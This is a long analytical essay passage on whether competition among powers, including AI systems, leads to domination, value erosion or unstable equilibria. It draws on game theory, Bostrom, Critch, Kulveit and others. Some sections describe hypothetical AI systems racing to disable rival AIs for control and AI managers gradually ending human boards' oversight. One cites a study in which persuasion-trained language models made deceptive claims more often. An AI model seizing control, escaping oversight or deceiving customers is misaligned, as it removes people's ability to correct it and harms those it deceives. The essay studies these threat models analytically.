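If power has no maximum, oligarchs can get so far ahead that the rest hardly affect their chances. The oligarchs are then like a small society of equals, which with these numbers can last only if it has at most twelve members. (The paper's formula gives 26, but among 26 oligarchs the gain from upkeep would be only 0.15, half its cost.) Papazyan concludes that in a large enough society only strong dictatorships and concentrated oligarchies are stable, and that present trends towards inequality will not correct themselves.

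### Which assumptions carry the result

The conclusion depends first on the assumption that power can grow without limit. If power is capped at 1, even a dictatorship fails in the simulation's setting once there are more than 614 agents, because so many small chances leave the dictator too little to gain from upkeep.

It also leaves out an equality that the model allows, in which nobody has any power. A dictatorship can last only if its subjects would lose more than they gained by acquiring their first bit of power. In a large enough society of powerless equals, the same is true of everyone. With the numbers above, equal powerlessness is stable in any society of five or more, but it can still break down if one agent gets a head start. In a society of ten, an agent that reached about a quarter of the maximum power would gain by continuing all the way to dictatorship, while the others would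 not gain by arming in response.

Whether resources grow with the number of agents matters even more. The main result assumes that agents compete for one unit of resources, however many of them there are. If each agent instead adds half a unit, so that two agents still share one unit, equality at full power is stable in societies of every size. Dictatorship then fails in large societies, because the subjects have enough to gain from arming. Papazyan shows in an appendix that equality survives if resources grow fast enough with population, and notes that most evidence suggests resources per person do not depend systematically on population. The theorem therefore fits a fight over a fixed prize, such as an oil field or a throne, better than it fits a whole economy.

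Agents in the main model care only about their own period. If they were instead patient enough, equality at full power would be the only stable outcome, because building power requires a temporary sacrifice but brings lasting benefits.

Finally, the weak cannot form coalitions in the model; Papazyan leaves coalitions to future work. This omission is serious if the model is used against balance-of-power theorists, who rely on such coalitions. Each weak agent in the model would gain little from arming alone, though, so a coalition might be hard to form. The model also never eliminates anyone. Its dictator is a hegemon over agents who could rearm, so even the most unequal outcome is not a singleton.

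### A decisive lead in AI

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* supports this with the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international organisations, and with technologies such as surveillance that could make a world order easier to enforce. But a trend towards larger units does not show that the last few will merge, since a world of three empires would fit the trend almost as well.

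*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a more specific route, in which one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. Whether it does depends on how long its lead is compared with how fast AI is improving. A project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its closest rival if capability doubles every year, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. To gain control, the leader would still have to disable its rivals before they could protect themselves.

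The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in work on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. Their simplest model has two AI systems. The leader tries to disable the other permanently, and the laggard tries to complete a defence first. Three lengths of time decide the result: the lag L between the two systems, the time A that the leader needs to prepare an attack and the time D that the laggard needs to prepare a defence. One system ends up in control if

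A < L + D

The model assumes that both systems take the same time to become capable of attack or defence, so this time cancels out. To make up for its late start, the laggard must be able to defend faster than the leader can attack.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as random. In one example, A averages 30, D averages 3 and L averages 15, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 3. The chance of a single winner is then about 0.3%. The table shows how this chance changes with the lag and with greater uncertainty about the attack time.

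| Average lag | Chance of a single winner if A has a standard deviation of 3 | If A has a standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% | 22% |
| 21 | 8% | 35% |
| 27 | 50% | 50% |
| 33 | 92% | 65% |

The model's confident answers depend on the narrow spread. Changing the lag makes much less difference with the wider spread, which seems more realistic for an event that has never happened. The model is more useful for working out what would change the odds. For example, slowing both sides helps the laggard because the lag stays the same. Suppose A is 100, D is 50 and L is 51, so that the leader just wins. If both systems had fewer resources and took 50% longer to attack or defend, A would be 150 and L + D would be 126, so the laggard would survive.

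Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attack is faster than defence, based on cybersecurity research. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 90% chance that the defender fixes a different flaw from the one the attacker found. But if both sides can find all ten, the defender can fix them all. More capable AI could therefore favour defence, at least where systems have a limited number of flaws and someone installs the fixes.

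A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. If a failed attack would provoke retaliation that reduced the value of that outcome to 0, the chance would have to be above 60%. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because a system that is behind may be destroyed while it prepares to attack.

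More rivals make a single winner less likely. If a leader has an 80% chance of disabling each rival and the chances are independent, it has a 33% chance of disabling all of five and an 11% chance of disabling all of ten. But the chances would not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, since one shared flaw might let the leader disable them all.

The model assumes that an attack either disables a rival for good or fails completely, that there is only one round, and that the two systems cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the last assumption by arguing that the leader could still attack after winning concessions, so the laggard has no reason to make them. They also doubt that the model suits conflict between AI systems and humans. This limits how well it applies to a singleton, because a system that had disabled every other AI would still have to deal with governments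 and armies.

### Would many AI systems merge or stay separate?

A world that starts with several powerful AI systems could still end up with one. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which competitors copy, buy or rediscover. The outcome depends largely on whether rivals can copy improvements faster than the leader makes them. A leader that keeps its best methods secret can widen its lead even when everyone else is improving quickly.

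Returns to scale could also favour a single system. If AI systems grow in proportion to their size, one that starts twice as large as its rival stays twice as large, and if larger systems grow more than proportionally, that ratio increases. Human organisations usually become harder to run as they grow, partly because employees have their own aims and managers have to monitor them. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, argued that copies of one AI with the same values would avoid much of this difficulty. An organisation of such copies could then grow far beyond the size at which a company becomes unwieldy. This assumes that the copies want the same outcome for the world, because copies that each wanted resources for themselves would compete with one another.

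AI systems might also merge by agreement. Two systems with different goals could jointly build a successor that gives weight to both, saving the resources they would have used to guard against each other. Each would have to verify the other's goals and check that the successor had no hidden loyalties. If they could do that, they might also be able to make a reliable treaty and stay separate. A treaty that covered the whole world and prevented any challenge to itself could also count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

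A partial merger can be unattractive even when it reduces spending on conflict. Suppose N equal rivals fight over a prize of 100, and each pays for its own arms and wins in proportion to its spending. Each is left with 100/N² after paying.

| Starting point | Payoff of each before a merger | After two merge: each partner | After two merge: each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rivals | 11.1 | 12.5 | 25 |
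| 4 rivals | 6.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 |

If two of three rivals merge, they gain, but the third gains much more. If two of four rivals merge, they lose, although all four would get 25 each if they all merged at the same time. A group of AI systems could therefore remain separate even though all of them would prefer a complete merger. If merging also made a system better at fighting, as Dai's argument suggests, pairs would have more reason to start merging.

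### Wendt's world state

Wendt, who had earlier argued that anarchy is what states make of it, concluded in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that anarchy will eventually give way to a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, people and states want others to recognise them as equals, but under anarchy the strong can refuse. Those refused recognition will fight for it, and advancing weapons make these fights increasingly destructive. Wendt expected the system to pass first through a society of states and then through collective security, in which all defend each against attack. He guessed that reaching a world state would take one or two centuries. He thought the earlier stages could last a long time or even reverse, but would be unstable as long as some people lacked secure recognition.

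The main objection to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is that it leaves too little room for choice. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon argued in 2005 that the claim contradicts Wendt's earlier work, since states that can remake anarchy through their dealings with each other can also decide to keep it. The forces in Wendt's argument can work against a world state too. Some peoples break away from large states because they want recognition, and a state whose weapons make it too dangerous to attack can win its rivals' respect without accepting a world government.

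## The view that competition lasts but destroys what the competitors value

Some writers think that even if several powers survive and nobody ends up in control, the outcome could be bad, because agents that have to keep competing will give up whatever doesn't help them compete. The survivors could be numerous, independent and even at peace, yet have lost everything that made their lives worth living.

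### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) questions the belief that evolution tends towards more valuable forms of life. It contrasts agents that put all their resources into surviving and multiplying with "eudaemonic" agents, which use some for things they value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play. Under free competition, the first type may grow faster.

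The paper describes two ways this could end, both in a future where people exist as software and can copy and edit their minds. In one, people replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same job better, much as a firm hires an outside accountant. Each replacement is profitable, but the eventual result may be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, love and leisure no longer give anyone an advantage.

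Art and humour might survive as ways of showing off ability, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts we can count on this, since software minds may find more efficient ways to prove what they can do. He concludes that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent these outcomes.

### How a small cost adds up

The argument doesn't need a large difference between competitors. Suppose two groups start with equal holdings. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a period. The other spends a little on things it enjoys and grows by 9%. After n periods, the ratio of the slower group's holdings to the faster group's is

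r = (1.09/1.10)ⁿ

and the slower group's share of the total is r/(1 + r).

| Periods | Ratio r | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1% |

This takes five centuries if a period is a year, but less than ten years if a period is a week, as it might be for software that copies itself.

The slower group never loses anything in this example. After 500 periods it has about five billion billion times what it started with, though growth couldn't continue that long in a finite world. If growth stops when the total reaches a million times its original size, which takes about 150 periods, the slower group still holds 20% of the total.

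What happens next depends on whether the groups can defend their holdings. If they can, their shares stay fixed. If the faster group can keep expanding into the slower group's territory at the same relative rate, the slower group's share keeps falling, and its holdings now shrink too. The bleak result therefore assumes that growth never runs out of room, or that agents can't defend their holdings once it does. It also assumes that the groups never agree to limit their competition.

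### Alexander's traps

The most widely read version of the argument is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for situations in which competitors sacrifice something they value to get ahead. When all of them do this, they lose what they valued and none of them is ahead.

In one of Alexander's examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food is scarce. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more descendants, and after some generations no rat makes art.

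In another example, a thousand fish farms share one lake. Each earns $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700. A farm that switches its filter off while the others keep theirs on earns $999, so every farm has a reason to switch off. If they all do, they earn nothing.

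These examples work differently, although Alexander treats them together. The fish farmers still want clean water and would go back to filters if they could make one another comply. The rats that cared about art have died out, so an agreement would come too late. Most of Alexander's human examples, such as arms races and second incomes spent on bidding up house prices, are more like the fish farmers' case. They show that competition can stop people from getting what they want, which is a weaker claim than that it will eliminate those wants.

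Alexander also gives four reasons why life isn't already as bad as the argument implies. Resources are sometimes abundant. Bodies have limits, so even a cruel slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. Firms and politicians often win by giving people what they want. People also coordinate through laws, customs and shared disapproval. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will keep up. For example, a coffee plantation has to offer wages that attract workers, but it would no longer have to if a robot could pick coffee more cheaply.

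### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a world that automates in this way. Companies start to use software to help managers make decisions, and it soon does most of the managing. Companies that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. People receive plenty of cheap goods, so they have trouble showing a court that the companies have harmed them. Countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. Eventually the companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

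Critch tells the story several times, varying whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether companies abandon the banks or the banks automate to keep their customers. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure pushes the world back toward it, whichever agent takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Correcting a single company or AI system might therefore change very little.

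In the fastest version, three networks of self-building factories avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Balance-of-power theorists hope for this kind of settlement, but it does not help the people who live in those sectors.

This view has trouble explaining why a company would keep producing while its own shareholders run out of food. A company that did what its owners wanted could compete just as hard and spend the proceeds on them. In the discussion that followed, Critch answers that boards would at first meet their AI managers regularly, then stop because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would prefer that all of them slowed down together, but none could safely do so alone. This explains how owners might gradually lose control, but not why the AI managers would let them starve, unless those managers had also acquired aims of their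 own or competition were so close that feeding the owners would ruin the company.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a fuller account of why people could lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today mainly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice help, but the need for human work and thought may matter more, and we have never seen what happens without it.

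Firms produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by working. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere and production follows it. States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue already need their citizens' taxes less and tend to listen to them less. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, whereas an automated police force cannot refuse an order. Harmful ideologies have also been limited because a culture that ruined its followers died out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can keep a culture going by themselves.

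The paper distinguishes a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In the milder case, people grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, as the slower group's share did in the growth example. In the worse case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use these resources more profitably.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to support everyone else would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This is a persuasive warning, but it doesn't show that such a government would turn against its citizens. Pensioners also depend on the state for money, and they keep getting it partly because they vote. The danger depends largely on whether elections could still remove a government that didn't need its voters' labour.

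*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. An interruption would give people more time to respond, but firms and states would still be under pressure to use the AI they already had as fully as possible.

### When erosion happens

Competition eliminates something valuable only if selection is strong and lasts a long time. Agents that do worse must shrink or disappear, and the same behaviour must keep winning. Many firms with comfortable profits waste money for decades, and states rarely disappear because they are inefficient. Selection could become much stronger among AI systems, because an owner can copy a successful one thousands of times and switch off the rest.

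The valued trait must also put its holders at a disadvantage. If the slower group's pleasures reduced its growth from 10% to 9.9% instead of 9%, it would still hold 39% of the total after 500 periods. Some valued things are no disadvantage or even help. People who trust one another spend less on locks, and rested workers make fewer mistakes. A comment on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* makes a related point about a model that plots how competitive a society is against how well it serves human values. Both can improve until the society reaches the limit of what is possible, and the model does not imply that the society must then move towards competitiveness.

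Honesty may be one value that does put a competitor at a disadvantage. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links Alexander's essay to an experiment by El and Zou, who trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, their models sold about 6% more and made deceptive claims 14% more often. Real customers, however, might punish a seller they caught lying.

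Differences between competitors must also persist from one generation to the next. Alexander discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement that encourages very large families. Its supporters calculated that if they started at 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half the population in three generations. The arithmetic is correct but assumes that the children stay in the movement. If 80% leave, each couple raises only 1.6 members of the next generation, too few to replace the parents. Software doesn't have this problem, because a copy has the same goals as the original. Exact copying can also protect good values, because selection can't favor other values if every agent shares the good ones and no copy ever changes. But a single agent with different values that multiplies faster could be enough to start selection against the good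 ones.

Finally, the competitors must fail to agree on limits. Slow erosion gives them time. If everyone agreed to grow at 9% per period and a cheat with a thousandth of the total grew at 10%, the cheat would need about 750 periods to reach half the total. The others could respond long before then if they could observe its growth and were willing to act. Critch points out that some industries have competed to raise their safety standards. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profitable AI becomes, the more a country loses by being the only one to restrict it.

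*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the traps look much less serious if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. If this means that a fish farmer counts a dollar lost by someone else as five cents, the farmer would still turn the filter off, because running it costs $300 and the benefits, $1 to the farmer and $999 to the others, are worth only about $51 to the farmer. But the farmer would have a much stronger reason to support a rule that made everyone use filters. A completely selfish farmer would pay at most $700 a month for the rule, while a 95% selfish one would consider it worth over $35,000. Farmers' concern for others could therefore lead them to pay for the inspectors, even if it wouldn't make them run their filters without inspection.

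### Competing now and enjoying later

Agents with other goals can also imitate pure competitors for as long as necessary. If the slower group in the growth example reinvested everything for 500 periods, it would then hold half the total and have about 96 times as much to enjoy as if it had spent a little each period. This strategy is more attractive the more the group cares about the distant future.

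Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" ones, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. One possible disadvantage is that a group with good values may have to postpone acting on them to keep up. Saving money for its descendants doesn't give members who have died the leisure they missed. The group also has to keep its values intact through hundreds of generations that never act on them. If it begins to spend while rivals are still growing at its expense, waiting has only delayed the erosion of its position.

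Secure property would remove much of the pressure, because an owner who can't lose what it has may use it inefficiently forever. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk guesses that defence is about 80% likely to beat attack in space, so that locusts would destroy only about 20% of the future's value on average. Nobody has fought such a war, but the outcome does depend on how hard defence is. The slower group can keep its 20% after growth stops if defence takes few resources, but a rival with four times the resources may take that share if defence takes many.

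Even perfectly secure property rights protect only people who own something. They wouldn't help a worker whose wages had fallen below the price of food, or stop a race for unclaimed resources. Owners can also lose influence without losing their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong starting position.

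### Hanson's defence of competition

Robin Hanson accepts much of the prediction but disputes that the outcome would be so terrible. *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains. Ems can copy themselves cheaply, so wages fall to roughly what it costs to run one. Most ems are copies of a few extremely productive people and spend most of their time working, and many exist only briefly. Hanson thinks most would still find their lives worth living, because they would descend from people who liked their work, and because poor people throughout history have loved, joked and wanted to go on living. Our ancestors might have disliked our values too, so our dislike of our descendants' values is weak evidence that they will live badly.

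Hanson also worries about too little competition. In essays from 2023 and 2024, which Kulveit and colleagues summarise, he argues that cultures now face less pressure to discard harmful customs and could drift into disaster. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this same check on culture, but Hanson thinks it is already failing among humans.

Millidge is more hopeful than Alexander for another reason. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge argues that harsh evolutionary competition produced human values. If competition gave our ancestors a capacity for friendship because cooperation was useful, it might do the same for other minds. In a reply to the talk, a reader objects that a capable enough AI could work out when to cooperate without caring about anyone, and that this wouldn't be friendship. Humans may have needed to feel friendship because they couldn't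 calculate its benefits case by case.

Hanson could accept the loss of friendship as long as the survivors were glad to be alive. But he assumes that ems are conscious, on the grounds that a copied brain has experiences like the original's. If unconscious software can do the same work for less, competition would replace the ems as well, leaving nobody whose life could be worth living.

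## Does unconstrained interaction settle, and how bad can a stable outcome be?

Many of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that agents reach an equilibrium, where none of them has a reason to change what it does. Real agents start somewhere else, watch one another and adjust, and each adjustment can change what the others should do. In Duffy and Kim's experiment, two of the three groups without a government came close to the predicted equilibrium, but the third did not.

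### Learning that goes in circles

Suppose a large population plays rock-paper-scissors in random pairs. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. After each round, the share of the population playing each move grows or shrinks by that move's average payoff, so a move that earned 0.1 on average becomes 10% more common. In the only Nash equilibrium, a third of the population plays each move. The population in the table starts near this equilibrium, with slightly more than a third playing rock.

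| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 22% | 45% | 32% |
| 9 | 29% | 16% | 55% |
| 13 | 72% | 19% | 9% |

Paper gains on rock, scissors gains on paper, and rock then returns with a larger share than before. The product of the three shares is largest when each is a third, so it measures how close the population is to equilibrium. Each round multiplies this product by (1 + a)(1 + b)(1 + c), where a, b and c are the three growth rates. Because the rates always add up to zero, this factor is less than 1 unless all three are zero. The product therefore falls in every round, and the population never returns to equilibrium.

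If agents adjust in tiny steps instead, the product hardly changes and the population circles the equilibrium. Over a full circle, each move makes up about a third of all play, so the averages alone would suggest that the population had settled. The same learning rule leads boats in a channel to a single custom, so whether agents settle depends on both the game and how they learn.

### Why no learning rule works everywhere

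Game theorists spent decades looking for a rule that always leads to equilibrium. A rule is "uncoupled" if an agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and everyone's behaviour, but not on others' payoffs. Most realistic rules are uncoupled, because it is easier to see what others do than why they do it. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) explained why the search had failed by proving that no uncoupled rule that changes behaviour smoothly and without randomness leads to equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium.

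One of their examples has three players who each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. They cannot all succeed, and in the only equilibrium each tosses a fair coin. Suppose the first player drifts to 51% heads while the others stay at 50%. If the third player's payoffs were slightly different, this would be the equilibrium, so a rule that works in that game must leave the first player at 51%. But the first player does not know the third player's payoffs and cannot tell the two games apart, so it must stay at 51% in the original game too. The same reasoning applies to the other two players. Because no player corrects their own drift, the system cannot recover from every small disturbance.

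The theorem leaves open whether agents will settle in any particular game they are likely to meet. Hart and Mas-Colell list several classes of games in which some uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium, including two-player games of pure conflict, so two people playing rock-paper-scissors could have settled under a different rule. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, they also found that agents who sometimes move at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, whenever the game has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) adds that in games with many players, one simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. These results are encouraging, but the games people face are not a random sample of all possible games, and a search that relies on chance may take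 a very long time.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that, in some games, no continuous rule can keep every equilibrium still and move all other behaviour steadily towards equilibrium, even if all the agents know one another's payoffs. Their example has two players with three moves each, and its equilibria form a closed loop within the space of possible behaviour. Because that space has no holes, such a rule would have to shrink a solid onto a ring, which is impossible without tearing it.

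This game depends on exact coincidences among its payoffs that almost all games lack. Without them, the players can always reach equilibrium by choosing one and moving straight toward it. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance. Milionis and colleagues extend it to approximate equilibria, where it holds for a range of games without such coincidences, but only for rules that stop at every approximate equilibrium.

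Agents can't head straight for an equilibrium without knowing where it is. Computer scientists proved in the 2000s that finding one, even with two players, is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Nobody has found a method for these problems that stays fast as they grow. The computer scientist Kamal Jain described the implication for economics: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market." Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that if a rule led to equilibrium in every game and agents could compute each of its steps quickly, every problem in PPAD would be easy. They prove closely related results for two families of rules, but the general conjecture remains open. The difficulty arises in the worst cases among large games, and people can find the equilibrium of a simple game like the miners' dilemma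 by hand.

### Settling on average

Agents can reach a correlated equilibrium more easily than a Nash equilibrium, which is a stricter condition. In a correlated equilibrium, agents' choices can depend on a shared signal, and no agent gains by ignoring it. At a crossing with a traffic light, for example, drivers stop at red because they expect the other road to have green. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules can reach a correlated equilibrium. The agents' shared history can serve as the signal.

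Agents can get close to an equilibrium by keeping their regret low. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move throughout. If every agent's average regret falls to zero, the average frequency of play converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call a folk result of their field. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed move.

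This is a weak test. Suppose two friends meet every day at one of three cafés, rotating through them in order. Meeting is worth 1 to each friend. Every café has a dry path and a muddy path, and taking the muddy path subtracts 0.1. If both always take the muddy path, each gets 0.9 a day. A friend who always went to the same café by the dry path would meet the other only one day in three, for an average of 0.33. Neither friend therefore has any regret by this measure, though both could have had 1 a day by taking the dry path to each café.

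*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs low-regret rules under which agents end up playing only inferior moves of this kind. A stricter measure checks whether an agent would have done better by replacing one of its moves with another every time it used it, which would detect an agent's use of the muddy path. But the paper also shows that play can remain chaotic even when agents do as well as possible by this measure.

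A society that never settles may do no worse than one that does. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) give conditions under which agents using a common type of learning receive at least as much in total, averaged over time, as they would at a Nash equilibrium.

### Can a cooperative strategy resist every invader?

A population can also adapt through evolution, in which successful strategies spread whether or not anyone understands them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist any small group of invaders. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the game is likely enough to continue.

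Tit for tat shows why. Suppose two rare types appear in a population that plays it. "Suspicious" players defect on the first night and then copy their partner's last move, while "patient" players retaliate only after two defections in a row. Tit for tat and a suspicious player take turns raiding each other, so tit for tat gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on. A patient player overlooks the first raid and gets 0, 3, 3, 3 and so on, which is worth more if the discount factor is above ⅔. Patient players get the same payoffs as tit for tat against everyone else, so they spread and tit for tat declines as long as a few suspicious players remain.

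Patient players also cooperate with one another, so cooperation survives this invasion. The theorem shows that the mix of strategies can keep shifting, but it doesn't show that the mix must end in defection. Boyd later showed that some strategies can be evolutionarily stable if players occasionally make mistakes, because mistakes reveal differences between strategies that would otherwise look alike.

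### What the folk theorem allows

If agents do settle, the folk theorem describes how many different outcomes could last. Game theorists widely knew the theorem in the 1950s, before anyone published it. A list of payoffs is feasible if the agents can produce it by mixing the possible outcomes of one round. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the theorem as follows.

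*Take any feasible list of payoffs that gives every agent strictly more than its security level. If the agents are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which these are their average payoffs.*

The proof is short. The agents follow a plan that produces the chosen payoffs. If one of them departs from it, all the others hold that agent down to its security level forever. Let v be an agent's payoff under a plan that is the same every round, s its security level, and b the most it could get in one round by departing. It has no reason to depart if

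v ≥ (1 − δ)b + δs, or equivalently δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − s)

Since v is greater than s, the fraction on the right is less than 1, so a high enough discount factor δ always satisfies the condition. For two miners who cooperate, the fraction is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), so the threshold for δ is ½.

But the proof also works for unfair plans. Suppose the miners toss a coin each night. On heads they leave each other's claims alone, and on tails the first miner raids while the second does nothing. The first miner averages 4 a night and the second 1.5. If either departs from the plan, they raid each other forever after, which gives each of them 1 a night. If δ is at least 0.8, neither gains by departing, so the second miner accepts being robbed on half the nights on average.

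Threats must also be credible, since agents might not carry out a punishment that hurts them too. With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by having them punish each other for a limited time and start again if either stops early. With three or more, the punishers receive a small reward afterwards. This requires payoffs that can reward one agent without rewarding everyone. Suppose three players each choose between two options, and all get 1 if all three choose the same option and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options from each other, but then they get 0 too. No equilibrium with credible threats gives these players less than ¼ on average, although their security level is 0.

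### A room at 99 degrees

The post *hell is game theory folk theorems*, by the blogger jessicata, shows how bad an outcome the theorem allows. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible. The heat hurts the prisoners but never injures or kills them. If they played only once, each would choose 30, because turning down one's own dial always lowers the temperature.

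Now they play repeatedly and follow a rule. Everyone sets the dial to 99. If anyone goes below the prescribed number, everyone sets it to 100 in the next round, and then they return to 99. The security level here is the highest temperature that the others can force on a prisoner. One who chooses 30 while the other 99 choose 100 gets

(99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3 degrees

The folk theorem allows an equilibrium at 99 degrees because 99 is better for the prisoners than 99.3. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 once cools the room by 0.69 degrees, to 98.31, for that round, but makes the next round one degree hotter. Turning the dial down is not worth it if the discount factor is above 0.69.

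A commenter on *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* objects that nobody would have a reason to punish. That is correct if the punishment lasts forever, as in that post's version. With the original one-round punishment, someone who refuses to punish cools the room by 0.7 degrees but makes everyone repeat the punishment, so the next round is one degree hotter than it would have been. The threat is therefore credible if the discount factor is at least 0.7.

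The better objection is that the threat of punishment deters only a prisoner who deviates alone. If two of them kept their dials at 30, the others could raise the temperature only to 98.6, so the two would be better off than at 99. The follow-up post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* extends the objection to a single stubborn prisoner. If that prisoner stays at 30 whatever happens, the others already face the maximum punishment in every round, so they lose nothing by turning their own dials down.

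A less extreme outcome is harder to escape, so it may last longer than one that is nearly as bad as possible. In that post's milder version, each defector raises the next round's prescribed number by one degree instead of triggering the maximum at once. If the prescribed number starts at 89, it does not reach 100 until eleven prisoners defect. A group that kept its dials at 30 while everyone else chose 100 would need 16 members to bring the room below 89 degrees.

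The theorem doesn't explain how the prisoners would come to follow such a rule. A reader of the explanatory post simulated learners who chose among four strategies, including the 99-degree rule, and favoured those that had worked well. In all ten runs, every learner ended at 30 degrees. The learners started with random strategies, so the simulation is evidence that the bad rule is unlikely to emerge, but not that it would collapse once everyone expected it. More plausibly, the rule began as one that made sense, such as keeping the dials high in a cold winter, and people kept enforcing it after conditions changed.

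### Those who cannot punish

The 99-degree room is terrible, but everyone who suffers in it has a dial. So each prisoner is guaranteed some minimum outcome, however poor, and all of them share an interest in ending the arrangement. In other arrangements, some victims lack both the guarantee and the shared interest.

Suppose the two miners wash their waste into a river, which saves each of them a little work and poisons a village downstream. If the villagers cannot affect the miners, the game leaves them out, and the folk theorem places no limit on what happens to them. Adding them as players with only one possible move would change nothing, because players with no choices can guarantee themselves only the worst outcome the others can inflict.

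The miners might trust each other, keep every agreement and reach an outcome that neither could improve without hurting the other. The poisoning still lasts because the only people with the power to stop it have no incentive to, which is what it means for a society to tolerate an outcome. Farm animals and people not yet born are in the same position as the victims. A little power helps, but may not be enough. Enslaved Africans revolted on ships and plantations, which raised the cost of slavery to traders and owners, but the Atlantic slave trade still lasted more than three centuries.

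A reader of the original post gives the example of honour killings, in which parents kill their own child partly because they expect their community to punish them if they don't. The parents are like the prisoners with dials, since each family might prefer that nobody enforced the custom, but the child has no dial. If the parents wanted the killing for its own sake, removing the threat of punishment would not save the child.

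Powerless beings do better when someone with power cares about them. Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807 and then used its navy against other countries' slave ships. The campaign at home relied heavily on people who had nothing to gain from it. Such concern can be part of an agent's payoffs, which changes the equilibrium, but the structure of anarchy does not produce it.

### The price of anarchy

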